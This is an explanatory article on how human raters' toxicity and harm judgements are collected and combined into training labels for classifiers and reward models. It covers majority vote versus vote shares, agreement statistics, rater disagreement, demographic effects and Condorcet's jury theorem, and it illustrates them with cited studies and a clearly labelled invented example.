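# Combining human judgements of toxicity and harm in AI training data

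## What raters are asked and what their answers become

Toxicity and harm labels are human judgements about text that developers collect in bulk to train software. Raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) read comments, conversations or chatbot responses and answer a question about each one. A program then learns to reproduce their answers on new text. Toxicity covers rude, abusive or hateful language. Harm is broader, since politely worded instructions for a burglary can also be harmful. Each piece of text that raters judge is called an item. Several raters usually judge the same item and they often disagree, but most training methods need a single answer per item. A rule must therefore combine the answers into one, and different rules can produce different results from the same answers.

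The best-known product of such judgements is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A developer sends it a piece of text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw is now closing the service, which will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

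### From the rater's screen to a trained model

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) showed crowdworkers comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and asked, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Workers could answer that the comment attacked its recipient, attacked a third party, quoted somebody else's attack, attacked in some other way, or was not an attack. At least ten people rated each comment. Before combining the answers, the researchers reduced each one to attack or no attack, leaving out the details about targets and quotation.

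If seven of the ten raters saw an attack, the dataset may store the majority label, which is the answer that more than half of them gave, here "attack". It may instead store the vote share, 0.7, which the literature calls a soft label when it serves as a training target. Or it may store the rater-level labels, which are all ten answers, each with an anonymous number for the rater. Only rater-level labels let someone else apply a different rule later. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on majority labels and on vote shares. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, usually by computing a score. Theirs computed the score from short runs of words or letters in the comment, and training adjusted the program until its scores came close to the stored labels. The researchers then ran a trained classifier over all 63 million comments in the archive. Raters had seen almost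 none of these comments.

Early in this process, the researchers' own judgement helps determine who can rate comments. They tested each worker on comments whose right answers they had already decided, and removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 per cent, which was about the worst 2 per cent. *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset about offensiveness in Reddit comments, applied the same threshold. The test catches people who click at random, but it may also catch the occasional rater who reads a comment differently from the researchers, and accuracy alone does not distinguish between them.

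A publisher can use the finished classifier to hold back high-scoring comments until a moderator has read them. A developer of language models can use it as a data filter, dropping the highest-scoring documents from the training text. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw warned in Tech Brew (2023) that it is easy to filter too much, because people with certain identities are harassed online so often that a toxicity filter may also remove much of the ordinary talk about them. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 29 filtered training text with Perspective and 61 evaluated language models with it. When the same classifier is used both to filter a model's training text and to evaluate the model, its mistakes are hard to notice because they affect both steps.

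Developers of chat assistants use a different method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers conversed with a model that offered two responses at every turn. Workers whose task was to provoke bad behaviour made harm comparisons by choosing the more harmful response. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from these choices to score each response, and tends to give the less harmful one a higher score. The score then serves as the reward in further training of the assistant. The person who held the conversation made the choice, so there was no vote on each item. Instead, the preference model combined many people's judgements by fitting a single set of scores to their choices.

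### Rating one item or comparing two

The Wikipedia question and the harm comparison differ in form as well as in subject. A rating concerns one item, and the answer is yes or no, or a point on a scale. For the Civil Comments dataset, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, offered raters four answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". To turn these into a yes-or-no label, someone has to decide which answers count as yes, and in particular how to count "Hard to Say". Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, note that finer scales produce more variable answers than yes-or-no labels do.

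In a comparison the rater sees two or more items and picks between them. *Ruddit* used comparisons for offensiveness on the grounds that they avoid artificial categories and draw on the rater's intuition. But a comparison has no zero point. A rater asked which of two innocuous replies is more harmful has to pick one, and the stored answer may look exactly like a choice between two vile ones. For much the same reason a preference model's score means little by itself, and Bai and colleagues work with differences between scores. A yes-or-no rating does separate toxic from non-toxic items, but raters would mark both an insult and a death threat "toxic", with no record of which is worse. Xu and Jurgens conclude that ratings and pairwise preferences capture related but distinct judgements, which suggests that a developer cannot simply convert one into the other.

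### What the wording measures

The Wikipedia question is about attacks on people, whereas Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is about the conversation. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The remark "This article is worthless garbage from start to finish" doesn't name or address anyone, so a careful rater may well answer no to the Wikipedia question. The same rater can consistently call it toxic in Jigsaw's sense, because it is rude and might drive the article's author away.

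Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it selects the wording for agreement rather than for fit with a prior idea of what an attack is. It would therefore have ruled out a phrasing that revealed real disagreement among readers.

Jigsaw's definition also changed before it reached the raters. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public version requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the rating scheme accepted either. Friendly swearing that bothers nobody, or a polite, reasonable but exhausting correction that makes everyone give up, can therefore be toxic under the rating scheme but not under the public version. The research page of Conversation AI, the initiative that created Perspective's models, likewise describes the score as similarity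 to comments that people have called toxic "or likely to make them leave". The public definition also refers to "someone" leaving, whereas Jigsaw's slides on the site of Data Council, a data conference, have "you". Raters asked about "someone" have to imagine another reader, who may be more or less sensitive than they are, instead of consulting their own reaction as they would with "you".

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so the content had apparently been holding some readers' attention. This finding counts against treating raters' answers as predictions of whether a comment will drive people away, though raters may still be right that the comment is rude.

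A platform with written rules can ask raters the narrower question of whether an item breaks one of them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guidelines apply to each item, since most annotation procedures don't keep that information. A reviewer can then check the label against the text of the rule, and may find that two raters who seem to disagree about a comment applied different rules to it.

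Bai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret harmlessness as they saw fit and did not aim to define it. They instructed workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. The paper gives two rather different examples of success: getting the assistant to help with a harmful project, such as a bank robbery, and getting it to use toxic language.

A rater who labels a text "toxic" or "harmful" may mean any of four things: that it offends them, that they think it would offend others, that it breaks a rule, or that they expect it to cause damage. A text can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. A polite and accurate plan for a robbery offends hardly anyone but could do a good deal of damage. A swear word about a football result may offend some readers and break a rule against profanity, but no damage is expected to follow. A worker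 who had to choose between an insulting reply and one useful for committing a crime had to decide individually how to weigh offence against damage, and the dataset records the choice but not the weighting behind it.

The four kinds of answer can also be wrong in different ways. A guess about other readers or a forecast of damage can be false, and a second person can check a claimed breach against the policy, but a sincere report of one's own offence leaves little room for error. This difference matters when answers are combined. Averaging five people's estimates of how many readers would take offence may well give a figure nearer the truth than most of the individual estimates. Five people's reports of their own offence are separate facts, so a three-to-two split does not show that the two are mistaken.

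### Personal judgement or one prescribed standard

The instructions can settle some of this in advance. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should openly choose between instructions that invite raters' personal views, which they call descriptive, and instructions that discourage them, which they call prescriptive. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a company that wants to consistently enforce one content policy needs prescriptive data. Such policies can be long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

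To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with instructions to ignore what other people might think. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and could open a detailed list of criteria. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. The table gives each group's average percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

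| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with one another no more than raters giving their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Raters appear to fill the gaps in a brief definition with their own opinions. Five years later, Xu and Jurgens still count unclear guidelines among the causes of inconsistent answers.

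The researchers picked posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher than these figures under any instructions. More importantly, a kappa of 0.78 is evidence that people can apply the criteria in the same way, but it doesn't show that the criteria are good. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of criteria may disregard the beliefs of people who had no part in it. Some subjectivity also remains, because no guidelines cover every case.

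Many datasets fall between the prescriptive and descriptive kinds. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and found two that fitted neither description. One gave raters eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and raters had to decide for themselves what was problematic. When instructions are mixed in this way, nobody can tell whether conflicting answers reflect a problem to fix or a difference of opinion. Under prescriptive instructions, they mean that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and the dataset's builder can fix either. Under descriptive instructions, they may simply mean that two people differ, in which case storing a single label discards the information the dataset was meant to collect.

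### An invented table of ratings

A small invented dataset lets us try different rules on the same answers. Five raters, R1 to R5, use their own judgement to label each of four comments 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic. Only R4 and R5 belong to the group that the comments mention.

| Item | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: in-group banter with a reclaimed slur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
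| C: a coded insult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: a bland remark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reclaimed slur is a term of abuse that its targets have adopted for their own use. A coded insult is recognisable only to readers with the right background knowledge. Classifiers are known to handle both poorly. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too readily and systematically misses implicit hate speech. Five answers per item is also realistic. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 1,983 posts from a Jigsaw dataset and found that five per post captured meaningful patterns of disagreement. The neat split between R1 to R3 and R4 to R5 is a simplification, since members of a real group do not all answer alike.

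None of the twenty answers measures welfare, meaning how well anybody's life actually goes.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Under a written rule that forbids certain slurs no matter who uses them, R4 and R5 would have to answer 1 for B. All five raters would then agree on B, even though R4 and R5 thought no worse of the banter. The form of the question matters too. If the raters had to pick the more toxic of B and C, R1, R2 and R3 would presumably pick B, and R4 and R5 would pick C. Between A and B, the table determines only R4's and R5's choices. The other three gave both comments a 1, so it is unclear whether they think the threat is worse than the slur.

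## How much raters disagree, and why

Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of pairs of raters who gave an item the same answer, averaged over all items. In the invented table, all ten pairs agree on the threat (A) and on the bland remark (D). On the banter (B), three raters answered 1 and two answered 0, so four of the ten pairs agree, and the split on the coded insult (C) gives the same count. Raw agreement is therefore (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.70.

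Raw agreement can be high simply because most comments are harmless and raters nearly always answer "not toxic". Suppose two raters each call 5 out of 100 comments toxic, with no overlap between their choices. They still agree on the other 90 comments.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

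Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their own proportion of "toxic" answers but assigned them to comments at random. For the two raters above, it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is about −0.05. In the invented table, R1 and R4 agree on two of the four comments. Each answered 1 half the time, so their chance agreement is also 0.5 and their kappa is 0. R1 and R2 gave identical answers, so their kappa is 1.

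Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, and still works when some answers are missing. On a rating scale it can also count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement in the table is 0.30, which is one minus raw agreement. Expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all twenty, ten 1s and ten 0s, differ. Whatever the first answer is, 10 of the remaining 19 are the opposite, so this probability is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.526 = 0.43.

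*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that an alpha of 0.80 is good and that data with an alpha below 0.67 should not be used to draw conclusions. The invented table's alpha falls well short. The paper also cites a review which found that most major papers on training assistants from human feedback report no agreement figure.

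### What a low alpha leaves open

Alpha is calculated from how many raters gave each answer to each item, regardless of which raters they were. A developer therefore can't tell from an alpha of 0.43 alone whether the raters were careless or some of them sided together against the rest. Suppose that R1 and R4 had been the two who answered 0 for B, and R2 and R5 the two who answered 1 for C. Each item would have the same number of 1s and 0s as before, so alpha would still be 0.43. But R4 and R5 would no longer side with each other against the rest. Four raters would each have departed from the majority once, which looks much more like ordinary slips.

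Distinguishing carelessness from different standards requires rater-level labels and far more than four items. Careless errors are scattered across raters and comments. When raters hold different standards, the same people repeatedly disagree about the same kind of comment. Researchers call this systematic disagreement.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the labels are right. R4 and R5 are the only raters in the invented table who belong to the group that the comments mention. If a developer dropped them, the remaining three raters would agree on everything and alpha would rise to 1, which would make the dataset look better.

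### Error, ambiguity and systematic disagreement

An error is an answer that the rater would withdraw on a second look, perhaps because they misread the comment or pressed the wrong button. Dataset builders usually look for indirect signs of errors. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who built the *DICES Dataset* of safety ratings at Google, removed 19 of 123 raters from one part of the data for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

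Individual errors are harder to spot because the stored answers don't show why a rater chose them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news comment that reads "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of five raters who were neither African American nor LGBTQ called it toxic, while none of five LGBTQ raters did. The four may have skimmed the comment and reacted to "gay" appearing close to "fear", or they may have imagined a hostile conversation around it, since they saw only the comment.

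Ambiguity means that the item or the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked raters to name the main toxic implication of Reddit comments for their dataset *ToxiREX*. One comment concerned people who described an earthquake in Turkey as God's punishment. Its writer doubted this, but hoped that Turks would believe it and so avoid a religious dictatorship under President Erdoğan. One rater recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, another that Erdoğan behaved badly, and a third that his government did. The comment arguably supports all three answers. A question that allowed several implications might have solved the problem, but more careful raters would not have.

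Another comment from Goyal and colleagues illustrates systematic disagreement: "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." All five raters from outside the two groups called it toxic, and none of five African American raters did. The first five may have missed the sarcasm about a double standard, or they may have understood it and found the comment rude anyway. Either tendency would probably recur on similar comments, but only the second is a difference in standards.

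Even a five-to-nil split between two groups of raters on one comment is weak evidence that the groups disagree systematically. If every rater were equally likely to give either answer, two groups of five would split completely on about one comment in 500, and the researchers picked this example from the most divisive of 25,500 comments. Showing that a disagreement is systematic requires a pattern across many comments.

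### How the ToxiREX raters explained their differences

The human-labelled part of ToxiREX contains just under 3,000 comments in six languages, with three raters for each language. Raters first said whether a comment might be toxic, or might seem so to somebody. Fleiss' kappa on this question ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Experts rated the English and Dutch comments and students rated the others, but agreement was not noticeably lower among the students.

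The raters then reviewed their differences on some of the English comments and sorted them by cause. They first corrected their own errors, while able to see the other raters' answers. They called a difference "orthogonal" if all the answers were correct, as with the earthquake comment, and "conditional" if it followed from an earlier difference. A difference was "subjective" if they disagreed but accepted the other reading as valid, and "disjunct" if none of these categories applied.

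Before any correction, the three raters gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on which detail of the implication the question asked about. When Schouten and colleagues counted corrected errors and orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure rose to at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, and disjunct cases alone made up no more than 9 per cent.

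The exercise does not show that most disagreement about toxicity is only apparent. It covered 47 of 499 comments, and the researchers chose ones on which the raters already agreed about the first four questions, including whether the comment was toxic. It therefore left out disagreement about whether a comment is toxic, which matters most for a toxicity label. The raters were also judging their own work, and it is presumably easier to accept a colleague's reading as valid than to call it wrong. Finally, "subjective" here usually meant that raters had understood a comment differently, which is closer to ambiguity than to a difference in standards, unless the same rater keeps reading comments in the same way.

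### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues tested whether better-qualified raters would disagree less. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental-health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response set out the limits of what an AI can offer. The psychiatrists had a written description of each point on the scale and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

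Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The researchers mainly measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor, and these ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means ratings of the same response differed more than ratings picked at random from the whole set.

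Much of this came from one psychiatrist, Rater C, who gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained these uniform marks, which look rather like the behaviour for which Aroyo and colleagues discarded raters. Rater C gave a response a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and few did. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

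Jafari and colleagues trace the ratings to different clinical philosophies. Rater A put avoiding harm first. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold response as a failure. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot know. People can rationalise their ratings afterwards, but Rater C's rule does account for the long run of 2s.

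The negative alpha does not prove that high marks from one psychiatrist went with low marks from the others, although the researchers also read it that way. Two raters who always gave 4 and 2 respectively would also produce a negative alpha, because one is stricter. A sample of three is also too small to show how common each philosophy is among psychiatrists. The study does show that qualified people with shared instructions can still apply different standards, and that a rule against uniform answers may remove one of those standards from the data.

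The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with average deviations of about 0.60 scale points, and least about those on ADHD, at 0.46. The difference is modest but statistically significant, so the ratings were least consistent where a bad response could do the most damage.

Experts may also rate conversations differently from other people. In DICES, the label from Google's in-house safety experts differed from the crowd's majority label for 34 per cent of conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent of cases, and only the crowd did in 4 per cent. The labels do not show whether the experts applied a stricter standard or noticed dangers that the crowd missed.

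### Whether groups of raters answer differently

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to compare groups of raters. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All the raters were in the United States, and each judged every conversation, so differences between groups cannot come from seeing different conversations. After some raters were removed, each conversation has 104 ratings, compared with three to five per item in most datasets. The remaining raters are 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. They are less evenly balanced by age, with nearly half in the youngest of three groups. A companion set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

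Latine raters had the highest within-group agreement on a measure that corrects for chance, but white raters had the highest when agreement was measured by the share who picked the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others, and that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise.

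Goyal and colleagues, at Google and Jigsaw, recruited an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool of people in neither group. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Overall, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a small but statistically significant difference, and 0.986 times those of the African American pool, which could be chance. The gaps were somewhat larger for identity attacks and largest for threats, where the ratios were 0.820 and 0.714.

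Raters can disagree a lot even when their averages are similar, however. In the invented table, R1 and R4 each call two of the four comments toxic, yet they disagree about both B and C. Goyal and colleagues found differences in both directions, which largely cancel out in an average. For about 12 per cent of comments, the mean toxicity rating of the African American or the LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Two groups of five raters from the same pool would sometimes differ by that much too, so identity cannot explain all of these cases. But 71 per cent of these comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly.

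The researchers then trained a classifier on each pool's answers and compared all three with the 2022 version of Perspective. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic comments |
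|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control pool | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

Of the three new classifiers, the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's answers did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. Raters recruited without regard to identity supplied the "correct" labels for Civil Comments, so a lower score there may mean the classifier has learned a different view of toxicity, not necessarily a worse one. The comparison shows that the choice of pool affects the classifier. It doesn't show that a pool drawn from the affected group always gives better results, since the African American pool's classifier scored lowest of the three on HateCheck.

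### Attitudes, and differences within a group

A rater's group may matter less than the beliefs that tend to go with it. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive (correlation −0.51), while those who believed that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (correlation 0.45).

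The raters' race made much less difference than their racist beliefs. On average, Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. By a standard conversion, race accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between raters in this sample and the racist-beliefs scale for about a quarter, though only 13 per cent of the raters were Black. Black and white raters' scores for the posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

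The link with attitudes is partly built into the scale, which measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists. Someone who denies it will naturally see less racism in a post. The correlations also rest on a few hand-picked posts. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, Sap and colleagues found weaker associations in the same direction. Still, attitude scores provide information that race alone does not, and a developer who balances a pool of raters by race may leave it badly unbalanced in attitudes.

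Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women have reclaimed. Their 21 raters judged texts containing slurs that target their own community, with 100 texts for each slur. Raters said how the writer had used the slur and whether they would report the text as hate speech. Agreement (alpha) was 0.15 within the LGBTQIA+ community, 0.06 within the Black community and 0.21 among women.

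Several things could explain these low figures. Chance and colleagues gave the raters no training, and short texts from social media often leave out who is speaking to whom. Alpha for the question about reporting was 0.18 when raters assumed that the writer belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed that the writer did not, so this piece of context helped very little. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history also played a part. The study had too few raters, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, to show how divided each community is, but it does undermine the assumption that any member can speak for the rest.

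The study also found that Perspective's scores matched the raters' answers poorly. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the answers raters gave when they assumed the writer was an outsider. Four years after Goyal and colleagues tested Perspective, it still appeared to miss much of what insiders would take into account.

### From a group's average to one person's answer

Suppose 60 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men call a comment toxic. With a thousand raters of each sex, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet predicting "toxic" for every woman would still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Inferring what an individual will do from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

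Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* whether group membership improves predictions of individual answers. They used 22,360 comments, rated for toxicity by 5,002 Americans who gave about 22 answers each. Their basic program learned from each rater's own answers. An extended version also had a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a control version, they shuffled people between groups, so any improvement could not come from real group membership.

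The extended version was not significantly better for any group. For women, the basic program scored 62.23 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic answers, the extended version 62.25 and the shuffled version 62.41. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a program trained on a person's answers may already have picked up whatever their group membership would add. The experiment doesn't rule out that group membership helps when nothing else is known about a person. It left out race and politics, and used comments on many subjects. The researchers expect group membership to be more useful when the comments are about the groups in question.

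In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in four datasets. Their statistical method gave every rater and every comment a separate baseline, so that one unusually strict person would not make a whole group appear strict. In a dataset of offensive Reddit comments and another of hate speech, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but combinations did. The number of hateful words in a comment influenced older raters more than younger ones. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An average over all older raters would hide these opposite effects.

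Not all of these patterns were stable. Maurer and colleagues divided the raters of a third dataset into two halves of similar composition that had judged the same comments, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These answers explain rather little because they are so close to a toxicity rating. The method also deliberately suppresses small or uncertain effects, so an effect it doesn't detect, such as one of gender, may still exist.

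These findings are compatible with the studies of groups. Goyal and colleagues show that groups can differ over particular comments, especially those that mention them, so changing the make-up of the rater pool may change the labels. Orlikowski and colleagues show that knowing a person's group adds little to a prediction of their answers once some of their own answers are available. A developer without Black raters therefore cannot replace them with an imagined rater who gives the average Black answer, and recruiting a single Black rater for each item would mostly record that person's opinion. Maurer and colleagues accordingly suggest collecting extra ratings where they are likely to matter. For example, comments with slurs against women should go to many women of different backgrounds, while comments that nobody finds controversial need fewer raters.

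## Majority votes and vote shares

Choosing the raters settles whose answers a dataset contains, but a developer who wants one label per comment still has to combine those answers. Majority vote and vote share give these results for the invented table:

| Item | "Toxic" answers | Majority label | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a threat | 5 of 5 | toxic | 1.0 |
| B: in-group banter with a reclaimed slur | 3 of 5 | toxic | 0.6 |
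| C: a coded insult | 2 of 5 | not toxic | 0.4 |
| D: a bland remark | 0 of 5 | not toxic | 0.0 |

Majority vote gives the banter the same label as the threat, and the coded insult the same label as the bland remark. The four comments have different vote shares, but these don't show who disagreed. B's share of 0.6 is the proportion of raters from outside the group that the comments mention. If two more members of the group joined the pool and answered as R4 and R5 did, B's share would fall to 3/7 (0.43) and C's would rise to 4/7 (0.57), flipping both majority labels.

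### The jury argument for majority vote

The classic argument for majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785 with juries and assemblies in mind. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters make mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

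Suppose each rater is right with probability p = 0.7. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 0.837 for five raters and 0.922 for eleven. If the assumptions hold, a developer can get good labels from mediocre raters by paying for more raters.

A question to raters has a single correct answer if it asks whether a comment breaks a clear rule or how many readers it would offend, but not if it asks whether the raters are personally offended.

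Raters can disagree often even when every comment has a correct answer. Five independent raters who were each right 70 per cent of the time would fail to agree unanimously on 83 per cent of comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about a similar share, around 85 per cent. Systematic disagreement would be stronger evidence than frequent disagreement that there is no correct answer.

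The assumption that raters are usually right has to hold for each kind of comment, not just on average. Most comments are harmless, so a rater can be right about 90 per cent of them and still miss most coded insults. If each rater has only a 0.4 chance of recognising a coded insult, a majority of five will recognise it with probability 0.317 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.247, so adding raters makes the label worse. The ten-question entry test that Wulczyn and colleagues gave their crowdworkers offers limited protection, because a worker could pass with 70 per cent while getting every subtle case wrong.

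Raters' errors are not independent when they share a blind spot. R1, R2 and R3 gave identical answers to all four invented comments. If they always did so, they would decide every vote, and a majority of the five raters would have the same accuracy as R1 alone, 0.7 instead of the 0.837 expected from independent raters.

Working conditions can also lead raters to make similar mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. It also describes a shift towards having workers check labels proposed by a model, which makes them more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to dispute it. Five people who confirm the same suggestion provide much less evidence than five who answer separately.

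Munir and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should treat disagreement as information about the diversity of human experience rather than noise. This is too sweeping if it means all disagreement, since the ToxiREX raters found and corrected errors of their own. But it is a fair objection to applying Condorcet's theorem by default, because the theorem assumes that whenever raters disagree, some of them are mistaken.

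### Opposite labels for similar comments

Majority vote can also produce inconsistent labels when different raters judge different comments, as they do in most large datasets. Suppose three of the five invented raters, picked at random, judged each comment. Of the ten possible trios, seven would label B toxic and three would not. Two comments like B, each with its own random trio, would therefore get opposite labels 42 per cent of the time. A classifier would learn from contradictory examples even though the pool's views were the same for both comments. The trios' vote shares would vary too, but they would average 0.6, the share in the full pool.

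The labels can differ more if the raters come from different pools. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Wich and colleagues, who separated raters inclined to see abuse from raters inclined not to. Both groups had judged the same documents, and the majority within each group set that group's labels. A classifier trained on the more lenient group's labels scored 87.5 per cent on those labels and 64.5 per cent on the stricter group's. Wich and colleagues formed the groups to differ, so two ordinary pools would presumably differ less. Still, the result shows that a classifier's score can depend substantially on which group's majority is treated as correct.

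### Training on Wikipedia comments

The main early comparison of majority labels and vote shares is the 2017 study by Wulczyn and colleagues. Their dataset contains 115,737 Wikipedia comments, each with at least ten raters. About a third are a random sample, and the majority of raters saw a personal attack in only 0.9 per cent of these. To get enough attacks to train on, the researchers added comments that users had written around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks, of which 16.9 per cent were attacks. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.45 (Krippendorff's alpha).

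The researchers trained eight classifiers, one for each combination of two types of program, two ways of breaking up the text and two types of label. They evaluated each classifier by its AUC and its Spearman correlation, both multiplied by 100 here. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random attack above a random non-attack, where the majority label determines what counts as an attack. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the classifier's scores matches the order of the vote shares.

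| Program and text features | AUC, majority labels | AUC, vote shares | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, letters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, letters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

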